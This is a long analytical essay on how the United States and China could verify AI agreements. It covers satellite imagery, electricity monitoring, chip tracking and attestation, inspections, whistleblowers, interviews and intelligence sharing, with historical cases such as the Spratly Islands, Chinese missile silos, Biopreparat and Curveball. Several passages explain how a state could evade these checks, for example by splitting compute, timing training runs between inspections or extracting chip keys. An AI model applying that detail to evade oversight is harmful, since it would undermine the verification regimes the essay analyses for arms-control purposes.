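A drop in published research is much easier to explain innocently for AI than it was for fission in 1942. Researchers may have joined a start-up that guards its methods from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Chinese databases may have blocked foreign access to a journal that people in China can still read. Researchers may also have changed their vocabulary. McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in recent years, at least in public, but they see no change in its goals for the defence industry. An analyst who counted mentions of the term might wrongly conclude that China had abandoned the policy.

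The Hefei group's silence would suggest that someone had made the work secret if its members all stopped writing about target selection within a few months of each other, kept their university posts and continued to publish on other subjects in journals that foreigners could still read. But the PLA would have the same reason to keep the software secret whether or not it waits for an officer's approval.

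## Tracking chips, power and data centres

Chinese officials control what their engineers may publish, but foreign companies photograph China from orbit without their permission. Twice in the past decade, such photographs have revealed something that Beijing had denied or not mentioned. Both times, they largely settled what China had built but did little to settle why. Outsiders should be able to scrutinise large AI projects in a similar way, because these projects need big buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few factories can make.

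### Guns on the Spratly Islands

Xi said at the White House on 25 September 2015 that Chinese construction in the Spratly Islands did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization", according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). This was looser than the promise people remember, because Xi described an intention and didn't define militarisation.

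The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in December 2016 that China appeared to have put defensive weapons on all seven of its outposts in the islands. On the two smallest outposts, analysts could see what were most likely anti-aircraft guns, about 20 feet long, with visible barrels. Smaller objects nearby had no clear barrels, and two specialists thought they were probably weapons for shooting down cruise missiles. Covers hid the equipment on Fiery Cross Reef, so AMTI inferred what it was from the size of the covers and platforms, which resembled those on the smaller reefs.

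China did not deny the weapons. The next day its defence ministry called the installations "mainly for self-defense" and compared them to getting a slingshot when someone is flexing his muscles on your doorstep, according to China Daily's *Nansha military facilities are 'fair and legal'* (2016). The foreign ministry's spokesman said that he did not know the details but that the construction had nothing to do with militarisation.

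Putting anti-aircraft guns on a reef militarises it in any ordinary sense of the word, but it is harder to say whether the guns were defensive. AMTI thought they would be the last line of defence for China's new airfields against cruise missiles, which gives the ministry's account some support. However, an airfield that can survive an attack is also more useful for launching one. In a March 2022 interview carried by The Independent, the American admiral John Aquilino described the same runways and radars as the ministry had, but said the islands were there to "expand the offensive capability" of China.

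China has also learned to cover its equipment. AMTI pointed out that missile shelters on the three largest reefs would, with their roofs closed, hide whether they held any launchers and how many. In 2023 China built nine fortified positions on Mischief Reef, and it keeps whatever it parks there under tarpaulins for weeks or months at a time. It has been less successful at hiding a group of vehicles that probably jam or intercept radio signals. AMTI found that crews often left their backs uncovered, probably because the antennas would not work otherwise. Similarly, a data centre is hard to conceal completely because it has to release its heat.

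### Missile silos in the desert

In March 2020, China began building missile silos near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. The Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, made them public about 15 months later. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, disclosed a second field near Hami in July 2021, and a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third in August (Kristensen and Korda, 2021). American officials had claimed for years that China meant to at least double its stock of warheads, but had given the public no supporting details.

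Analysts identified the silos by shapes and spacing. At Hami, they saw dome shelters over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. Global Times noted at the time that some people in China suggested the holes were foundations for wind turbines. Its editor-in-chief wrote that China should "neither confirm nor deny" the reports and let the Western media imagine the rest. He was giving his own opinion, but the government has behaved much as he advised. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 320 silos in the three fields and find that Beijing has barely acknowledged building them but has not denied it.

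In November 2025 the government published its first full policy paper on arms control since the discovery, repeating that it kept its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the paper neither acknowledged the build-up nor explained the reasons for it. Kristensen and Korda listed eight possible explanations, among them surviving a surprise attack, getting past American missile defences and acquiring an arsenal that suits a great power. They also considered a "shell game", in which China would load only some of the silos and leave an enemy to guess which, but they thought one large field would have been enough for that.

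Analysts still disagree about how many silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept it could have happened unseen. In spring 2024, they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for anyone to load a missile beneath them. The crews were probably repairing faulty lids, which American intelligence had blamed on corruption in China's missile force. No image can show whether a missile in a closed silo has a nuclear warhead.

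Even so, an analyst who has identified a data centre knows much less about its purpose than one who has identified a silo, which is for a missile.

### Ten ways to check an AI agreement

Neither the Shenzhen understanding nor any treaty limits how much computing China or the United States may devote to AI. But the amount matters when judging a rival's plans, such as a possible secret Chinese project to build general AI.

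*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting when a state trains a larger AI model or builds a larger data centre than an agreement allows. The paper measures the size of a training run by its *compute*, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with decimals. It groups the methods by how much the monitored state has to permit.

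| Group | Methods | What the monitored state has to permit |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellites and other remote sensing; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence | Little or nothing |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Visits by foreign inspectors |
| Hardware-dependent | Chips that report their location; chips that report forbidden uses | Rules on how manufacturers design advanced chips |

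"National technical means" usually refers to satellites and other sensors, so including whistleblowers stretches the term. The grouping is still useful because it separates methods that need no permission and can start immediately from those that need new chips and may take years.

### Pictures and heat

Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, which is enough to make out cooling units on a roof and lorries delivering equipment. Infrared cameras can also detect a data centre's heat, because nearly all the electricity its computers use becomes heat that has to leave the building. Wasil and colleagues think this makes infrared especially promising for finding hidden data centres.

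Neither kind of picture shows which chips are inside or what they are doing. A hot building with a large electrical substation might be a data centre, a bitcoin mine or a factory. A state could also make a site look like some other energy-hungry plant, put it where satellites can't see it, or divide the computing among smaller sites. Satellite pictures are therefore most useful alongside other information to compare them with. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, uses them to evaluate what governments have told it and to plan its inspections.

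In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give satellites a smaller role than Wasil and colleagues do, treating the images as a supplement to more robust methods. They differ largely because their standard is to catch a government determined to conceal a violation. Satellites are already good at showing roughly what a rival has built in the open.

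### Electricity

A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. An analyst who knows how much electricity each chip needs, including its share of the cooling, can divide the site's supply by that figure to estimate the number of chips, and then the FLOP.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a site drawing 150 megawatts (MW) continuously would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours, less than one part in 7,500. An analyst needs figures for one substation or power line. She might estimate its capacity from satellite images, but to learn actual consumption she would need a meter that the other government had agreed to or grid data obtained by spies.

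Wasil and colleagues compare monitoring energy use to how economists have tested China's reported growth against its electricity consumption, finding signs of exaggeration. The comparison is encouraging in that electricity figures were harder to manipulate than the official growth figures. But the economists were looking for a broad discrepancy across a whole economy. Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations, and that converting energy into FLOP reliably needs more research. A data centre with its own generator also draws less power from the grid, where an outsider might measure its consumption.

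### Chip production and sales

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for data centres. They argue that a hidden data centre may be hard to find, and that finding a single large site matters less than it did because software increasingly lets several data centres train one model together. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

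Some of the records needed for tracking already exist. Customs data can show a surge in imports that a region's known data centres would not explain. Banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, just as American banks already report transactions that look like money laundering. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting it for AI chips.

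Trade records are most reliable for chips that cross a border openly through a known buyer. They are less reliable for smuggled chips, purchases through intermediaries and stock that a country acquired before anyone was counting. Reuters had this last problem with the A100 chips named in Chinese patents. Customs data also exclude chips that a country makes for itself. China manufactures AI chips, including Huawei's, so Washington would need access to Chinese factories to count them properly. Inspectors have such access to nuclear plants in many countries, but no country has agreed to it for chip factories.

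### Declarations and visits

In a declared inventory, the government being checked lists how many AI chips it has and where they are. A dishonest government could leave some out, but the list would still make other evidence more useful. For example, it would let an analyst who finds a 150 MW data centre missing from it identify a violation without knowing what the data centre is for.

Neither the United States nor China gives the other such a list, and China's recent record on nuclear materials is discouraging. China used to report its stock of separated plutonium, which can go into reactor fuel or bombs, to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Kristensen and colleagues note that it has not done so since 2017.

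Inspectors could check a declaration through site visits. Scher and Thiergart describe a deliberately simple version, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology and could begin as soon as two governments agreed. Counting chips at the factory as well would strengthen the check, because inspectors could compare the number made with the number found. They could learn more by visiting AI developers and examining documents, training records and perhaps code.

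Inspectors can't visit a site that nobody has declared or found, and even a perfect count of chips shows only what the chips could do. The more inspectors learn about what the chips actually do, the closer they get to a company's trade secrets and an army's plans.

### Records of chip use

Operators of large data centres already keep logs to bill customers and find faults. In "compute accounting", an operator would give the verifier a register of everything its chips had done. The verifier would then test the register and assess whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run.

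One test is to rerun part of a declared job and check whether the result matches. But the same program can give slightly different results on different runs, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A verifier therefore has to know how large a difference can occur without cheating. The two governments would also need a set of computers that both trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

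Another test uses power meters or similar sensors in the data centre to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and compares the estimate with the register. This could expose work the operator left out. Identifying the work from its power consumption alone is much harder, particularly if the operator tries to disguise it.

A simpler measure would restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering a question produces only a short text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. Such a group could run a finished model but would be inefficient as part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect the measure to need only small changes to existing technology. It would do nothing about the Shenzhen understanding,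 though, because an army that uses AI to recommend targets is running a finished model.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious methods get evidence from the hardware itself. A verifier could check roughly where a chip is by having it answer signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within five milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip appear further away than it is, but not nearer. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better protection before a verifier could rely on this method.

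A chip could also attest to its workload by recording which program it loaded and signing the record. Some of the necessary features are already common, because cloud customers want proof that nobody has tampered with their software. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but they describe unsolved technical problems and severe security problems, including whether a state can trust the manufacturer. China has already raised this last objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to make chips track their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

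A separate device attached to the chip might be easier for both sides to accept, since they could vet it together. It could copy the data passing between chips and check that the traffic matched the declared job, or take snapshots of a chip's memory. The device could sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable devices as work to be done.

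Scher and Thiergart are nonetheless fairly hopeful that governments could verify many AI agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. That is true of counting chips, but such access requires governments to admit foreigners, which neither Beijing nor Washington has shown it is willing to do. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state could probably get around the chip-based methods and the attached devices until engineers improve them substantially. The methods that could show the most about what a chip is doing are currently the least ready for use.

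### How long an inspector has

Colossus, the American company xAI's data centre in Memphis, ran 200,000 chips on about 300 MW, or about 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling. A site with 100,000 similar chips would therefore need about 150 MW.

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100. Suppose also that an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. That is about ten times what the most powerful models had taken by 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues. The site would reach the limit in about a month:

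100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | About 29 days |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | About 14 days |

An inspector who came every 90 days could miss a whole run at the 100,000-chip site, because the operator could start the day after one visit and finish two months before the next. At the 10,000-chip site, she would arrive at least three times during the run, but the site would be harder to find because it draws a tenth of the power. Ten such sites working together could also finish in 29 days if they lost no time sending data to one another, though in practice they would lose some. This possibility is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

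The estimate of 29 days is uncertain. If an analyst could estimate the number of chips only to within 20%, the range would be 24 to 36 days. Chips twice as fast would halve the time.

Construction gives more warning than training does, so a verifier would do better to look for sites under construction than to wait for them to start work. Even construction can be quick and hard to see. xAI said that it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and it used an existing factory building, so less of the work was visible from above than at a new site. The silos at Yumen went about 15 months without a public report. If a data centre built as fast as Colossus went unreported for that long, it would have time for about 11 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. However, analysts now know better what to look for, and governments may have seen the silos before the public did.

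By the same figures, a register of chip use has to be nearly complete to rule out a violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The 100,000-chip site has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would fit into 8% of them. An operator who could account for 90% of the year's work would still not have ruled out a violation. Missing chips cause the same problem. If factories had made a million chips and inspectors could find only 950,000, the other 50,000 could finish the run in 58 days, although some of them might have broken.

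### Below the threshold

Much military AI would fall far below such a limit, because adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training a large one from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per fragment of text. Adapting a model with 13 billion parameters on 100 million fragments of military writing would therefore take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which eight of the chips in the example could perform in about 40 minutes. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to keep verification from intruding on everyone else. A program like ChatBIT, the PLA researchers' version of Llama, would almost certainly fall outside that range, and so might the software that lets a drone pick its own target.

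Nuclear monitoring has a similar lower limit, since it can detect large tests but reveals very little about tiny ones. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The international monitoring network had recorded two small seismic events near the site that day. Kristensen and colleagues report that the network's operators could not determine the cause because the events were far smaller than the 500-ton explosions that the network can identify with confidence.

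### One data centre, several users

Above the threshold, a verifier may know a lot about a site and still not know its purpose. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast. Outsiders know the reactors' location and type, and have watched a cooling tower for steam to judge whether the first had started. By some estimates, the pair could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. The parties could all accept that figure and still disagree about what the reactors are for. China insists that they are civilian. The Pentagon says that Beijing intends to use its new nuclear facilities to produce material for warheads, while some experts point out that such reactors are a very inefficient way to make it.

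Data centres are more ambiguous than reactors because they can switch jobs within minutes and serve remote users. If hardware can eventually attest to its workload, a verifier might learn which model a cluster ran and what data went into it. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that such methods could help to check. But if the model is dual-use, identifying it would not reveal whether its user was a civilian or a soldier.

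The same difficulty applies to American sites. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, so the company that had built Colossus for its chatbot also had a military customer. A Chinese analyst could estimate Colossus's monthly computing capacity from its power supply, but the power supply would look the same whether the chips were answering students' questions, simulating proteins or drafting target lists for a military headquarters.

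## Using insiders, interviews and intelligence services

The people who run a data centre know what its chips are for, even if outsiders cannot tell. A programmer who worked on a drone's targeting software could say whether it waits for an officer's approval, and a signed order could show who told her to remove that step. Such testimony and documents are the most direct evidence of purpose because they show what somebody decided. But a government that punishes disclosure can make them harder for outsiders to obtain than access to any building.

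A Soviet insider exposed a weapons programme that foreigners had only suspected. However, false accounts of weapons from Iraqi insiders helped to start a war.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development and production of germ weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

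*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet leadership decided to use genetic engineering to make more effective germ weapons at about the same time as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes that claimed to do civilian work. The cover was plausible because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons.

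In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a Soviet military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Within a year, Russian émigrés in West Germany had published reports of an accident at a weapons plant, and the US government had asked Moscow for an explanation. But anthrax does occur in livestock, and Soviet journals published articles supporting the official account. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in 1986 and found their explanation plausible. He changed his mind after his team visited the city in 1992, interviewed victims' families and mapped the victims' movements, which showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

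By 1989, open sources had shown that a deadly outbreak had occurred near a closed military site, but not what caused it or that a network of supposedly civilian institutes was working on weapons.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France. He described the size of Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs. His institute had also studied how to spray germs from low-flying cruise missiles, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Yet he told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty. If that is true, even the head of an institute could be a poor witness to the government's intentions.

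### The Kremlin's papers

Soviet documents contain some of the information that Pasechnik could not provide. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal memoranda that Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, had collected. In December 1989, weeks after the defection, officials decided to keep up the story about Sverdlovsk. In January, the Foreign Ministry suggested that Moscow tell the West it was investigating and that it exchange some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

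On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Mikhail Gorbachev an account of it. Hoffman calls the account very selective and concludes that officials were lying to each other and to the president as well as to foreigners. It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before then. Even a perfect lie detector would not expose a false statement by a leader whose officials had misled him, because he would believe what he was saying.

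In July a group met in Zaikov's office to draft what Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze would tell his American counterpart. The draft included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Such papers are excellent evidence of intent to deceive, but foreigners read them only long after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What the visits could not settle

After long negotiations, American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. At a virus institute in Siberia, a junior employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox, according to Kelly's later account. The employee's superiors denied it. The institute was not one of the two laboratories in the world permitted to keep the virus.

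Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped prepare its institutes to deceive the visitors. That December he joined a Soviet team that inspected American sites. He later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own, and that the visit convinced him it wasn't. It is a rare case in this history of a hostile and well-informed inspector being shown that a denial was true. He emigrated to America in 1992 and told officials there what he knew.

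Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. The Spectator (1993) reported some signs that people were disobeying him. Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on further visits, but foreigners saw only civilian sites before the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, and they never entered the main military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again said the work had been purely defensive.

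Zilinskas writes that the records of the Soviet biological weapons programme are still secret. Katayev's papers mostly concern the cover-up. Nearly everything outsiders know came from Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to learn about top-level decisions and got some of their information from military colleagues in relaxed moments. They could describe what they had made much better than why the Politburo wanted it.

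### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In 1999 an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany began telling its intelligence service that Iraq had fitted out lorries as germ-weapon laboratories. The Americans knew him as Curveball. They received about a hundred reports of his claims, but the Germans would not let them question him properly. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the lorries to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Three days later, UN inspectors visited the site where Curveball said the lorries were kept and found a wall across the route the lorries would have taken. American forces found no such laboratories after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball told a British newspaper that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

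An analyst should first ask how an insider could know what he claims. Pasechnik ran the institute he described, and British officials could question him for as long as they liked. American officials relied on Curveball's account of a site but could not test him on it.

A witness's motive is harder to use to judge reliability. Curveball wanted asylum and a new government in Baghdad, but Pasechnik also wanted asylum, as will almost anyone who informs on a dangerous state. Discounting every witness with something to gain would leave hardly any. It makes more sense to ask whether the witness gains only if the story is true, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding informants only after someone has confirmed their claims.

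An informant's claims need independent confirmation. Powell told the Security Council that he had four sources for the mobile laboratories. American military intelligence had labelled one of them, a defector, a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning never reached the people preparing the speech. The wall was better evidence than any of the four sources because it did not depend on an exile's motives or on what another exile had said.

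Some insiders had been right about Iraq. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but Western officials cited him mostly as proof that Iraq had concealed its earlier germ programme, which was also true. In 2002, according to the journalist James Risen, the CIA asked about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to find out about the scientists' work. All of them reported that the work had stopped, and the agency did not pass this on to policymakers. The witnesses with the best access contradicted what US officials expected, so analysts have to check convenient reports as carefully as inconvenient ones.

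### Protecting whistleblowers

Several recent papers propose using insiders to check agreements on AI, mainly limits on research and on training large models. A verifier could also ask these insiders about military use. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. One reason is that such projects may leave little other evidence. About half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and nobody knows how to find every group of eight chips.

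Scher takes as a model the American financial regulator, the SEC, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The comparison is weak because SEC informants report companies and can be protected by the government that pays them, while someone who reported a secret PLA project would be accusing the government that controls the police and the border.

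*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a draft treaty that would protect whistleblowers. Governments could not prosecute or dismiss people who reported violations in good faith, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. Other parties to the treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe-conduct papers. The draft leaves out cash rewards, partly because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

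An informant also has to reach someone without being noticed. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages don't help an engineer whose employer has tampered with her computer or pointed a camera at her screen. They propose that the verifier secure an office near the workplace and that the employer regularly send all the relevant staff there. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give anyone away. An employee could read what her employer had declared about her work and say whether it was true. She could report a false statement without knowing about the whole violation.

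The Soviet case suggests how much such a scheme would have to achieve. Alibek put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000 at its height. If it averaged 20,000 over the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would produce one every 300 years. To have an even chance of a report within a year, each of the 1,000 would need about a 1 in 1,400 chance of coming forward, roughly 200 times the Soviet rate. One case can't establish a reliable rate. Most Biopreparat employees also could not travel or did not know enough to be useful sources, but a secretive government would try to recreate those obstacles.

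AI projects are also much smaller than Biopreparat. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and they expect automation to reduce the number needed. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. At least for a state-run project, that seems a better judgment than Scher and Thiergart's view that such programmes are likely to be effective. A rule about drone strikes may be easier to expose than the software behind it, since every crew that uses the drone has to learn the rule.

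Beijing would have strong reasons to refuse. Its secrecy laws criminalise many of the disclosures to foreigners that the treaty would protect, and it would expect the CIA to recruit spies in the verifier's office. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned around 20 of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. Washington would also dislike the terms. It charged Edward Snowden under the Espionage Act in 2013 for disclosing surveillance programmes, and under this treaty it might have to let a Pentagon contractor describe a classified drone to Chinese officials and then move to Shanghai.

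The two governments might find a narrower immunity easier to accept. They could agree on a short list of facts that anyone may report, such as whether a weapon can fire without an officer's approval, and keep every other secret protected. A government could still prosecute an informant on an unrelated charge, such as tax evasion, and the other side would struggle to prove that the prosecution was retaliation.

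### Who else is in the room

Interviews do not depend on anyone volunteering. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China question researchers, whose home governments could oversee the interviews and prevent misconduct. They cite a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. An engineer in Hefei, interviewed beside a Chinese official, would say that an officer approves every strike whether or not it was true, so her answer would be little better evidence than the official statement.

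In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, and take people abroad with their families to do it. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported that by 7 March 2003 his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. American officials took such reluctance as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. But an Iraqi scientist with nothing to reveal also had reason to be afraid, because Saddam's security service could not know what he had said in private. Refusals were about as likely whether or not Iraq was hiding weapons, so they were weak evidence that it was.

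Iraq accepted those terms because the United States was threatening to invade. Nobody can put China or the United States under that kind of pressure. Either country would worry that an expert it sent abroad might not come back. If it kept the expert's family at home to prevent this, the expert could no longer speak freely.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise that both governments might find easier to accept, in which interviews would be private but the questions would come from an agreed list. A government could ask its staff afterwards whether the foreign interviewers had kept to the list, though this would also give it an excuse to ask what the staff had answered. Interviewers could put the same questions to many people and look for contradictions. Officials can rehearse a cover story with a few managers, but it is harder to prepare every technician, as the remark about smallpox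 showed.

Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA requires polygraph tests for its staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher suggests using a poor result only as a reason to look further.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly tell their officials to report violations, even ones a superior has ordered. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter, and the replies ran to nearly 700 pages. A similar order from Xi to the PLA would be a fairly risky signal to send if China had a programme, since it would invite officers to inform on it. The risk would be much lower if the officers understood that they should ignore the order.

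### Following staff and money

A verifier could look for a secret project by tracking where AI experts work, since the project would have to recruit them from somewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. If 30 of these people left their jobs in the same spring without naming a new employer, the verifier would have reason to ask questions. The draft's precedent is a centre that opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It paid the scientists it tracked, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

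Tracking individual researchers and engineers would be most useful against a secret attempt to build general AI, because that would need people whose absence others would notice. Adapting a finished model to choose targets takes only ordinary engineers, and there are too many of them to track.

A government might also refuse to give its rival a list of its most valuable scientists. In January 2012 a bomb killed an official from Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said he had recently met international inspectors and suggested that leaks from UN bodies had helped his killers. Iran offered no proof, but another government could easily have the same fear.

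Scher proposes searching financial records for purchases, chip rentals and hiring. These records are most useful when the money passes through a foreign bank. If the PLA pays a state-owned company in yuan through a Chinese bank, an American investigator probably won't see the payment without a spy or a hacked computer. The amounts may not stand out either, since the PLA's published AI contracts have been small on average. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because a government can forge accounts. To do so, however, it needs accountants who will keep quiet.

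### Giving secrets to an international body

Intelligence services can look for all of this without the other government's consent. International bodies usually can't, so they rely on their members. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board secret satellite photographs of North Korean sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. The photographs had identified the right sites, but North Korea refused to let inspectors in and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

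The draft by Scher and colleagues would create an office to receive and protect such material. It also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If the CIA reported a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to show China the report. The same clause conflicts with the draft's promise to protect informants' identities. The CIA would probably withhold its best information, because agencies usually share secrets under the rule that the supplier decides who else may see them. The draft mentions that rule as a possible model, but the office would receive little unless the rule overrode the sharing clause.

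Another weakness of the draft, which the germ-weapons treaty shared, is that every member of the executive council must consent to the inspection of a suspected site. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

### Accusing a government in public

A government that uses secret evidence in public may expose the person who supplied it. Britain kept Pasechnik's name out of the press until 1993, and the first protests to Moscow were private. This secrecy protected him and gave Gorbachev a chance to end the programme without humiliation, but it also let Soviet officials keep denying it without public consequences.

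If the accuser withholds the evidence, the accused can call it a forgery. This happened after the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. The agency asked Iran to respond to the documents but was not allowed to give it copies of much of the material, and Iran said they were fabricated. After the false American claims about Iraq's weapons, many governments will also hesitate to accept an American accusation that they can't check.

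Governments usually protect a secret source by using the source's information to find evidence they can show. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the UN displayed photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had helped analysts identify the missiles, but the ambassador could make his case without mentioning him. An informant who revealed a hidden data centre could be as useful, because a satellite could then photograph it. If she reported instead that the PLA had removed the requirement for an officer's approval from its drone software, there would be nothing to photograph, and publishing her report could expose her because only a few colleagues might have known about the change.

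## Checking limits on military use

If the PLA stopped requiring an officer to approve each drone strike, its software would change, but commanders would also have to issue new orders and crews would train differently. In a war, the drones might fire sooner than any person could have decided. A verifier could therefore break the Shenzhen promise of human involvement into five narrower claims and look for evidence of each.

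### Five claims behind human control

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | Could open sources supply it? | Could a software change undo it overnight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy requires human approval | Directives, laws, papers submitted to the UN | Governments | Usually, though secret orders may differ | No |
| Command procedures state who approves what | Rules of engagement, orders, staff manuals | Military headquarters | Rarely | No, but a new order could |
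| The weapon's design prevents it from firing without a human command | Code, wiring, test reports | Manufacturers and armed forces | Hardly ever; patents and tenders give hints | Yes, unless the lock is physical |
| Crews train to approve and refuse attacks | Training manuals, exercise reports, observers' notes | Military units | Partly | No, but it could make the crew unnecessary |
| A person approved each past attack | Console recordings, command logs, wreckage | The attacking force; its enemy may have the wreckage | Rarely | Not for past attacks, but the next could differ |

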